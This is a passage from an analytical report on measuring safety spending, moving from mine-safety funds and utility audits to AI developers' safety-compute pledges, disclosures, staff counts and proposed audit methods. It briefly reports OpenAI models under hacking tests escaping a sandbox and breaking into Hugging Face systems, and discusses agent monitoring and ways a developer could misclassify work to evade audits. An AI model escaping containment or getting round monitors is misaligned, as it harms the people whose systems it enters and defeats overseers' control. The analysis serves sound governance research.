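China's compulsory work-safety funds cover many more industries and use a different base for each. Under the 2012 national rules, coal mines had to set aside 30 yuan per tonne mined where gas levels were dangerous, 15 at other underground mines and 5 at open-pit mines. Builders set aside a percentage of the project's cost, and makers of hazardous chemicals a percentage of revenue. The money can pay for things like ventilation, gas monitoring, training and emergency equipment. In 2022 the government kept the system and raised the amount for the most dangerous mines.

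Charging by the tonne has some advantages over requiring a share of spending. A mine can't reduce what it owes by moving its offices to another company, and it owes more if it is more dangerous. But the rule mainly requires firms to set money aside, and they carry over what they don't use, so a mine can make every required contribution while its fans stay broken. Anyone checking the fund needs to look at the withdrawals, what they paid for, and whether the fans work.

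South Korea's former rule for financial firms, often called the 5-5-7 rule, was closer to the ratios that raters apply to charities. Regulators introduced it in 2011, after a cyberattack disabled the systems of Nonghyup, a large bank. IT workers had to make up at least 5% of a firm's staff, security workers at least 5% of its IT staff, and security at least 7% of its IT budget. A firm that fell short had to disclose this and explain why, much as in India.

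A firm could meet the 7% floor by cutting other IT spending, without spending more on security. Suppose a bank has an IT budget of 100 billion won and spends 6 billion of it on security. It can reach 7% by moving 1 billion won from other IT to security. It can also leave security spending unchanged and cut the total budget to about 85.7 billion won, perhaps by delaying the replacement of old systems, which could make the bank easier to attack. Spending more on modernising its systems would lower the ratio.

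Regulators let the rule lapse around the end of 2019, as they moved towards letting firms choose their own security measures and holding them responsible for the results. A fixed percentage undermines that approach, because a bank that had met it could defend itself after a breach by citing its 7%. Comparing the number of breaches before and after 2019 would not show whether dropping the rule was wise, since attackers also changed their methods and most banks moved more of their business online.

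### California's reports on authorised and actual spending

California regulates utilities' safety spending without setting a fixed percentage. Every few years, a large gas or electricity company tells the California Public Utilities Commission what it plans to spend on work such as replacing pipes and clearing trees from power lines, and the commission decides how much the company can recover from customers. The company then files a yearly Risk Spending Accountability Report, which compares authorised and actual spending on each safety programme and explains large differences.

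The history of Pacific Gas and Electric shows why regulators wanted this comparison. In 2010 one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. An audit for the commission later found that the company had been spending less on its gas transmission system than customers were paying for. California utilities may generally move money between purposes after the commission has set their rates, because a plan made years in advance will be wrong about some things. But without the comparison, nobody outside the company can easily see when money meant for safety work has gone elsewhere.

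The report compares what the company did with what it had said was necessary, given its own pipes and risks, rather than measuring the share of its budget spent on safety. This suits companies that differ a lot from each other, but it relies on the original plan being sound. A company that asked for too little can spend every authorised dollar and still have dangerous pipes, and one that asked for too much will look negligent if it finds a cheaper way to do the work.

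The amount of work done helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose the commission authorises $50 million to replace 100 miles of pipe and the company spends $40 million, or 80% of that amount. If it has replaced all 100 miles, it has saved its customers $10 million. If it has replaced only 60, each mile has cost about $667,000 instead of $500,000, and 40 miles of old pipe are still in the ground.

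## What AI developers have pledged and reported on safety spending

California's utility regulator compares what utilities plan to spend on safety with what they later spend, but no regulator seems to do this for AI developers. The companies decide what to promise and what to report. They also choose the denominator, so two figures of 20% may not be comparable. The best-known promise came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

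### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The team had four years to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

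The denominator was the compute that OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, so the pledge would not grow when the company bought more chips. OpenAI did not define "secured" or publish the amount, but the term probably included capacity that it had contracted for and not yet received.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute to use over four years, or 25 a year. Its pledge would then have committed 20 units to alignment research, or 5 a year. If its total compute use tripled every year, the share going to safety would have fallen quickly.

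| Year of the pledge | Compute used | Compute for alignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Second | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| Third | 225 | 5 | 2.2% |
| Fourth | 675 | 5 | 0.7% |
| All four | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

OpenAI would have met the wording of its promise while using 2% of its compute for alignment. The tripling is an assumption, but the company's compute certainly grew fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. The world total was also growing.

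OpenAI's own staff and outside writers soon dropped the words "to date" from the pledge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) gave the full wording, but also quoted a tweet by Leike saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily be read as everything it would have by 2027. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a proposal from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it 20% of the company's "compute budget". In the example, 20% of all the compute used over four years is 200 units, ten times what OpenAI promised.

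### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, and both leaders left. In his resignation post, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI had never given it the promised compute.

Given the accounts of several anonymous sources and Leike's public complaint, it seems safe to conclude that the team did not get what its leaders had expected. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the announcement promised the compute for work on a problem, not only for one team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could in principle have made up the difference.

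OpenAI later relied on this broader reading. On 1 August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but both parts of the ratio had changed. The denominator was no longer limited to compute secured by that date, which made the promise much bigger. The numerator had grown from research on aligning superintelligent systems to "safety efforts", which could include testing and filtering products already on sale.

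To check the original pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it has since used on alignment, and which teams' work it counts. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these, whereas a charity's tax return can show whether it missed a 65% programme floor. Even a leaked figure for one year wouldn't be conclusive, because the pledge gives OpenAI until July 2027 to finish using the compute.

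### Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further than OpenAI by reporting what it actually used. On 17 September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI now performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.)

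Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in a sample week, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the same figures. The week was 13 to 20 July, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

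The 6% is a share of all research compute, while the 12% is a share of only the compute that AI-run research used. If AI-run research used a quarter of the total, the safety share of the other three-quarters would have to be 4%, because a quarter of 12% plus three-quarters of 4% is 6%. AI-run research also can't have used much more than half of the total, or its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of all research compute.

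Both figures leave out the compute Anthropic uses to answer customers' requests. If research took half of the company's compute that week, safety research took about 3% of the total. A developer whose products become more popular could therefore report that safety work takes a stable share of research compute, even as it takes a shrinking share of total compute.

When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and so called its estimates of safety spending conservative. If, for example, 6 of every 100 research chip-hours were for safety and another 10 served both purposes equally, Anthropic's method would give a safety share of 6%. Splitting the shared hours would give 11%, and counting them all as safety would give 16%. Outsiders can't tell how much the method lowered the estimates without knowing how much dual-use work there was. The method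 was still the better choice for a company reporting on itself, because any error understates its safety share.

Compute may also be the wrong thing to count. IT之家 reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so the share of compute spent on safety doesn't directly measure overall effort. Business Today notes that some of this research depends more on people. Ten researchers who spend a month designing a test for deception might use less compute than one colleague's training experiment uses in an afternoon.

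A single week is a short period for measuring work that comes in bursts. If safety used 6 units of compute every week and other research used 94, a large non-safety training run that added 100 units in one week would cut safety's share from 6% to 3% without reducing its compute. Anthropic also chose which week to report. That is no reason to think it picked a flattering one, but a charity rater would not accept seven days of accounts. The company plans to publish these measures regularly, which should show how typical the July figure was.

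### How news reports changed Anthropic's ratios

Two other news reports described Anthropic's numbers differently. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that between 6% and 12% of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". The article replaces research compute with all compute, and safety work with monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work. It also presents shares of two different totals as a single range. A reader would reasonably guess that about 9% of Anthropic's total compute goes to safety. If research took half of that total, safety research would account for about 3% of it.

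EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published more than a month later, kept the denominator but changed the second numerator. It describes the 12% as the share of Anthropic's research compute that AI-driven research used. On that reading, the 12% does not measure safety work.

Reuters, Business Today and Bloomberg all treat the 12% as a safety share, so that is probably what Anthropic meant. But they may be repeating a common misunderstanding, and the arithmetic is consistent with either version, since AI-run research could have used an eighth of the compute in both cases.

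These reporters had little reason to distort anything. The phrase "of the compute used for research carried out by AI" is hard to fit into a sentence for general readers, so they gave the number without it. OpenAI's pledge lost its "to date" in much the same way. Both shortened versions usually made the safety effort look larger than the original wording justified, so a company that wants to seem careful has little to gain from correcting them.

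### OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. This figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's old 20% pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the figure and says that OpenAI won't charge customers for the system. OpenAI introduced it in response to a July incident in which OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

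This 20% is a markup on some of OpenAI's work, like the indirect cost rates that universities add to research grants. If the covered work uses an amount c of compute and everything else uses e, the monitoring uses 0.2c and its share of the total is

0.2c / (1.2c + e).

Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute before monitoring. If the monitoring system covers 10 of them, it adds 2 units, slightly under 2% of the new total. Even if it covered all 100, it would add 20 units, or 16.7% of the new total of 120, so the share can't reach 20%.

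The numerator is different too. Monitoring catches dangerous behaviour while a system is running, whereas Superalignment was supposed to find ways of building systems that don't behave dangerously. Both deserve money, but a developer can't meet a research pledge by paying for monitoring. Monitoring costs also rise with the amount of risky work. If OpenAI doubles the work that needs monitoring, its bill doubles as well, and an outsider who saw only that bill might think the company had become twice as careful.

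Anthropic also has monitoring costs, because a system screens every action of the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform before they carry it out. In August, the system blocked about one decision in 47,000. The news reports don't make clear whether the 6% includes the compute for this screening. If one developer counts such costs as safety work and another counts them as part of running its agents, their safety shares will differ even if they do the same things.

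OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks to strengthen its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. A spending ratio is a poor measure of a pause like this. The delay may have cost OpenAI more than its monitoring did, but chips that a company leaves idle for safety don't appear in any safety budget. The ratio can still rise, because the denominator includes less other work. If a developer normally uses 6 units for safety and 94 for other research, and halves the other research for two weeks, its safety share rises from 6% to 11% although the safety team does nothing new. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together, and part of that shift would come from the denominator.

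### The count of safety staff

The only comparable figures for several developers cover staff rather than compute. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, whose 2026 article appeared in Mint, asked the companies how many people worked on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which is at most about 3.4% of their combined workforce, estimated at 11,000 or more.

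Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It defined safety work broadly, including alignment, protecting systems from attack and protecting users' mental health. Besides people with "safety" in their job titles, it considered staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, so they could be counted in the numerator but not the denominator.

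OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none would provide a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 was well below the number of Anthropic staff who mainly work on making advanced AI less dangerous. OpenAI said that its safety teams were large and growing.

The objection has some merit. If 600 engineers at the four companies each spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would do the work of 120 full-time staff, and a search of job profiles would probably miss all of this work. Adding it would raise the total to 493 and the share to about 4.5%. A 10% share would require a total of around 1,100 people, nearly three times the number Glass.ai found. Public profiles could conceivably miss that many because these companies are secretive, but the companies could have shown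 this most simply by publishing their own count. The claim that "everyone works on safety" also resembles a charity's claim that its whole office is programme staff.

The columnist concludes that the companies' safety effort is small compared with their rhetoric. The share is low, but it depends heavily on who is counted in the total. The 11,000 presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If only 4,000 of them did technical work, including all 373 safety staff, safety staff would make up about 9% of the technical workforce.

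Headcount is also a poor measure of what a team achieves. At DeepMind, a core team of about a dozen people, out of around 4,000 staff, did most of the work on predicting protein structures, for which the chief executive shared a Nobel Prize. The columnist uses this example to argue that small humanitarian projects bring tech firms outsized publicity. It could as easily show that a small team can do very important work if its employer gives it what it needs. According to Leike, OpenAI sometimes failed to do that.

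Outsiders can also estimate a developer's safety share from its published research. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, found a clear downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's publications. Its author acknowledges that the company may be doing as much safety research as ever, relative to its other work, and that the people who build its products may have started publishing more. The measure also misses unpublished research, so a developer could raise its share by publishing more of its safety work or by keeping more of its capabilities research secret.

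### The figures compared, and what other developers disclose

| Figure | What it counts | Share of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% pledged | Research on aligning superintelligent systems | Compute secured by 5 July 2023 | July 2023 to July 2027 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, at least 20% pledged | Safety efforts across the company | OpenAI's computing resources | None stated | Altman's post of August 2024 |
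| Anthropic, about 6% reported | Safety work, excluding work that serves capability equally | Compute used for AI research | 13–20 July 2026 | Soni |
| Anthropic, about 12% reported | The same | Compute used for research carried out by AI | 13–20 July 2026 | Soni |
| OpenAI, about 20% reported | Monitoring of risky work | Compute cost of the work it covers | From August 2026 | Constantin |
| Four developers, at most 3.4% estimated | 373 people working full time on safety | More than 11,000 employees | 2026 | Mint |

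No two rows allow a fair comparison between developers, so one can't conclude, for example, that OpenAI promised three times as much as Anthropic delivers. Comparing OpenAI's original pledge with Anthropic's 6% would require knowing OpenAI's research compute for the same week and how much of it went to alignment. In the earlier example of a company whose compute triples every year, a 20% pledge amounted to 2.2% of compute by the third year. The July figures date from just after the third year of OpenAI's pledge ended.

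Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements, though it acknowledges there is no standard method. Google DeepMind gave the columnist no numbers, saying only that safety had always been a top priority and that an extensive team across the company contributed to it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, didn't reply. Glass.ai's count did not include Meta. None of these last three companies appears to have published what share of its compute, staff or money goes to safety.

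Outsiders have suggested ways to get better figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log and classify all the compute they use, and the AI Futures Project wants auditors to enforce a minimum for safety.

Ordinary financial reporting won't show how much AI developers spend on safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic filed an S-1 in October 2026. An S-1 is the document a company gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. US accounting rules require such companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not to separate safety from the rest. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, already publish their research totals every year, and these include phones and headsets as well as AI.

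## Measuring and auditing an AI developer's safety share

A developer can truthfully report very different safety shares depending on whether it counts compute, money or staff. Suppose it spends $140 million a year on researchers' pay, of which $40 million goes to safety researchers. It also spends $960 million a year on research compute, of which safety researchers use $60 million. If all researchers earn about the same, safety accounts for 29% of the research staff, 6.3% of the research compute and 9.1% of the research money ($100 million out of $1.1 billion).

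### Compute, money and staff as units

How a company divides its compute shows which work it puts first when teams want more than it has. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. A count of staff or salaries would not have shown that cut. Computers can also log their own use, whereas researchers would have to estimate how they divide their time, as charity staff often do.

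A compute share undercounts work that depends mainly on people. It also rewards safety teams for choosing experiments that use more compute. A team that tests every version of a model instead of every tenth version uses ten times as much compute and may learn little more.

Measuring the safety share in money combines pay, chips and grants to outside researchers in one figure, and companies already have auditors who check spending. But the share changes when prices do. The cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted in Hindustan Times. If the developer's compute bill rose by 60% and nothing else changed, its safety share would fall from 9.1% to 8.1%, because its safety researchers use less compute per person than their colleagues. A developer that owns its chips, or rents them from its parent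 company, also has to choose an internal price for them. A low price would raise its safety share if its safety department consists mostly of people, much as an insurer can improve its ratio by paying its own clinics more.

Staff numbers capture work that compute figures miss, but a developer can raise them by changing job titles. They also become a worse measure of the amount of research as AI does more of it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People judge their own productivity poorly, but even a much smaller gain would make access to AI agents matter as much as the number of researchers. If safety researchers got fewer agents than their colleagues, their share of the research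 would fall without any change in their share of staff.

Compute is probably the best single unit for an audit, but it needs its own accounting rules. Several laws apply only to models or developers above a certain cost or amount of compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how cost and compute are counted create loopholes in these laws. They propose seven principles meant to make gaming harder, keep companies from avoiding useful safety measures and produce consistent figures across companies and countries. An *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also calls for clear standards for measuring and reporting training compute.

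Those standards address developers near a legal threshold, who gain by leaving compute of any kind out of their totals, whereas a developer that wants a high safety share gains only by leaving out compute that didn't go to safety. If the threshold and the safety share used the same total, a developer couldn't choose a different counting method for each.

### What counts as safety work

A lot of spending makes AI safer but would happen anyway because the business needs it. Developers run classifiers, small AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, such as instructions for making malware. These prevent harm, but a company with millions of customers could hardly do without them, and they cost more as sales grow. Similarly, security against theft keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and also protects the company's most valuable trade secret.

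Evaluations can also serve two purposes. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network reveals danger, and also shows engineers which skills the model still lacks. Monitoring keeps a company's AI agents from doing damage, which lets the company trust them with more work.

Measuring what a rule achieves would mean counting only the spending that the company wouldn't have chosen for business reasons, but invoices don't show which spending that is. Reporting classifiers, security, evaluations and monitoring on separate lines is more practical and lets readers include or exclude each one.

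Separate budget lines don't help with dual-use research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want and also makes it a better product.

Checking whether a project improves a model's scores on safety benchmarks is a poor way to decide if it counts as safety work, because general capability gains can raise those scores too. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined language models' scores on standard ability tests into a single capabilities score for each model, and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A developer could therefore build a more capable model in the ordinary way and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

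By that standard, a company's largest training run could count as safety work. A high correlation means that the developer would have got most of the improvement without any safety research. The test can still be useful, since a more capable model may really give fewer false answers.

More recent proposals are based on the research itself instead of test scores. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate them because the company knows so much more about the work. It proposes that developers publish the code and results of research done with any compute that they report as used for safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mostly need to check that the work had been published.

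But researchers who have to publish their code may avoid experimenting on the company's newest systems for fear of leaking them, and those systems may need study the most. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests letting developers withhold some code, for example if it would reveal a model's design. Safety researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would have to make sure that any advances in capabilities were still published. The group also considers dropping the publication requirement and having auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much its findings would improve the company's best models. That estimate would be hard to make, but it is closer to what a regulator wants to know than a yes-or-no label.

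### Dean and Larsen's audit method

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen set out a detailed method for classifying compute. It starts with a log of every workload, or job, that the company's chips run. Each entry gives the chip-hours used and a type: research, customer use, internal use or monitoring. A research entry also names the job's owner, identifies its code and data, and links the job to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started, so that an auditor can trace the chain. For customer use, the log shows whether the conversation is later used in training.

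The company then converts its chip-hours into one unit, such as the equivalent number of H100 hours. Suppose safety teams use 100,000 hours on H100s and other researchers use 100,000 hours on newer chips that are three times as fast. Safety has half of the raw hours but only a quarter of the converted hours. The conversion involves some judgement, because a new chip may be three times as fast at one kind of work and twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

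Next, AI systems and people classify each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. Without this estimate, the classified workloads would not account for all the company's chips.

The company would publish the results regularly, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would give the percentages, explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the outside auditor verifying it couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that developers publish under California's SB 53, then moving to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements bring real liability. They expect liability to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards will want to be sure they aren't lying.

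They still worry that executives could deceive the auditor, or that employees could hide work from their own leadership. Two of the misstatements they fear most don't require explicit deception: a company could misclassify capabilities work as something else, or have it done on compute outside the company. The second is like a charity moving its administration to an affiliate. They recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company has done neither.

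Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that unrecorded computing is a problem for almost any limit on AI research, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, a company could break a rule that delays its use of new models in its own research by running them on chips that nobody effectively monitors, so an inspector has to account for all of its chips. A safety share has the same problem, because an auditor can classify every recorded job correctly and still get the ratio wrong if the total is incomplete.

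### One disclosure and several safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate their method with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

The safety share is 4% if it means other research as a share of all compute. Research uses 68% of the compute, so the same work is 5.9% of research compute (4/68). Counting the classifiers, which use another 4%, raises the safety share to 8% of all compute, or 11.1% of research and classifier compute combined (8/72). The company could put any of these figures in a press release without changing any workload, and the highest is nearly three times the lowest.

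The choice of denominator matters even more when the company changes what it does. In a second version of the disclosure, from Dean and Larsen's blog post on the proposal, capabilities research falls to 19% of all compute and other research rises to 11%. Most of the remaining compute goes to customers. Other research now has 2.75 times its earlier share of all compute, but its share of research compute has grown more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 36.7%, because capabilities research shrank so much. The change in its share of all compute is a better indication of how much more safety work the company did.

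Some proposals favour a much wider category than safety research. IFP, a US think tank, suggests giving developers incentives to move resources out of automated AI research if it becomes too dangerous. Those resources would go towards making that research safer, making society more resilient, or spreading AI's benefits through customer use and new applications. If all of the imaginary company's customer service, classifiers and other research counted towards these goals, the favoured share would be 29%, most of it the company's ordinary business.

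### Counting any capability benefit as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's method for its July figures, which counted work as capabilities when it advanced both equally. A strict rule leaves the auditor less to argue about, because researchers whose project clearly makes models more capable can't get it counted as safety work by explaining how much it also helps safety.

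But the rule can discourage good safety work. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two projects of the same size. The first would make its next model much less likely to deceive people and slightly better at programming. The second would fix a rare and minor fault, with no other benefit. Only the second counts as safety work, so a developer that needs a higher safety share has a reason to choose it. South Korea's rules for building sites create the same problem by excluding head lamps because the lamps also help people work.

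The line may be less strict in practice. Dean and Larsen also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities. They acknowledge many edge cases and argue that the exact definition isn't very important, as long as companies can't use this compute for work that greatly advances capabilities. That is reasonable if the goal is to slow capabilities research, because a few misclassified projects make little difference to a category that starts at 64%.

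A safety share depends heavily on how safety is defined. Suppose 10 of the 64 points are dual-use work. Under the strict rule, safety gets 4 of 68 points, or 5.9% of research, but counting all the dual-use work as safety would raise that to 14 of 68, or 20.6%. The 4% therefore probably misses some useful safety work. It probably also includes some research unrelated to safety, because the category is defined by what it leaves out. For example, it might include a study of which professions use chatbots most.

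### An error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. How useful this is for measuring a safety share depends on what the 6% is a percentage of.

| If the error is 6% of... | Possible error, as a share of all compute | Effect on a reported safety share of 4% |
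|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 points | The true share could be anywhere from 0% to 10% |
| Capabilities research | 3.8 points | The error is almost as large as the share |
| The safety share itself | 0.24 points | The true share is between 3.8% and 4.2% |

The first reading best fits the proposal's purpose, because the disclosures express everything else as a share of all compute. An auditor with a 6-point error could easily confirm that capabilities research had fallen from 64% to 19%, but couldn't tell whether a company that reported 4% for safety had done any safety research. The errors might not all fall in the safety category. Capabilities work disguised as customer service would leave safety's share of all compute unchanged, though it would raise safety's share of research.

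One part of the proposal would let outsiders check the small non-capabilities category directly. The company would describe perhaps 30 projects from it, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the category's compute really went to capabilities work, the chance that a sample of 30 would include some of it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. Outsiders would still have to recognise capabilities work from its description, but they could focus on the 4% rather than search the company's entire log.

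### What an outside reviewer can publish

An auditor who sees all the evidence may not be able to show it to anyone else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff and to data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An auditor of the safety share would need similar records.

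Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

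In the published version, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. They also removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out. Readers therefore learn that METR concluded, with little confidence, that there was no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but they can't check its reasons.

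Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, and it also counts against making companies publish safety research that turns out to improve capabilities. But it is convenient for the company, and outsiders can't judge how much of the missing evidence it applies to.

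METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite redaction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the company's public report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which an outsider with only that report could not have established.

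An auditor of a safety share could probably publish more than METR did. Competitors can't learn how to train a better model from a percentage of compute, and they shouldn't be able to learn it from descriptions of the 30 sampled projects either, if the company has classified them correctly. If the company wanted to redact a description because rivals could use it to make their models more capable, that would be a good reason to doubt the project's classification. The company could still have legitimate reasons to withhold details, for example if describing a safeguard would help people get past it.

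The auditor's independence matters more when readers can't see the evidence. KSL reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR therefore has no fees to lose if it criticises a developer, but the developer can still decide not to invite it back.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a mandatory system. Developers would file confidential reports on the automation of their research every quarter and whenever something important changed. They would choose their own accredited private verifiers, but would also have to accept audits assigned by the government. The government would publish a combined report once a year. If developers filed their compute logs in the same way, officials could examine evidence that a company would never publish. But an industry-wide figure would hide the differences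 between companies. If one developer spent 2% of its compute on safety and another with the same total compute spent 10%, the public would see only the average of 6%.

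## Designing a safety spending rule for AI developers

Even if auditors could measure an AI developer's safety share perfectly, a spending rule would still need a minimum percentage and a penalty for missing it. Proposed minimums range from 5% to a third, but they use different denominators.

### Proposed minimums and the reasons for them

In 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of AI scientists, called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Bengio and colleagues asked for the same share in 2024, to cover both safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project would apply minimums to all of a developer's compute, for example 25% for safety research and 70% for serving outside customers, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.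 A proposal on an online forum also set the safety share at 25% of compute, starting once AI reaches a specified level of capability.

Requiring a third of research compute for safety can amount to the same thing as requiring a quarter of all compute. If capabilities research takes half of a developer's compute and safety takes 25%, safety gets a third of research compute (25 out of 75). Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, safety would also get 25% of all compute, but capabilities research would get only 5%, so safety would make up 83% of research compute.

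The one-third figure, which means spending one dollar on safety for every two on other research, looks like a judgement about priorities, because nobody knows how much safety research would be enough. The AI Futures Project describes its 25% and 70% as examples. It gives a clearer reason for starting with a 5% safety floor, which is that little harm would follow even if companies secretly spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the floor once the arrangement was producing safety results without much progress on capabilities. In its projections, safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective capabilities share to 10%.

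A percentage can be calculated if someone first decides how much to give up for it. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and the value of its services grows with the square root of the compute behind them. If customers pay for all the extra safety work and can lose at most a fraction b of the value of their services, the safety share can be as high as

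s = 0.5 − 0.45(1 − b)².

The table applies this formula to several shares. The last column uses Gan's assumption that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

| Safety share of all compute | Customers' share | Loss of service value | Increase in the rate of safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
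| 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 36% |
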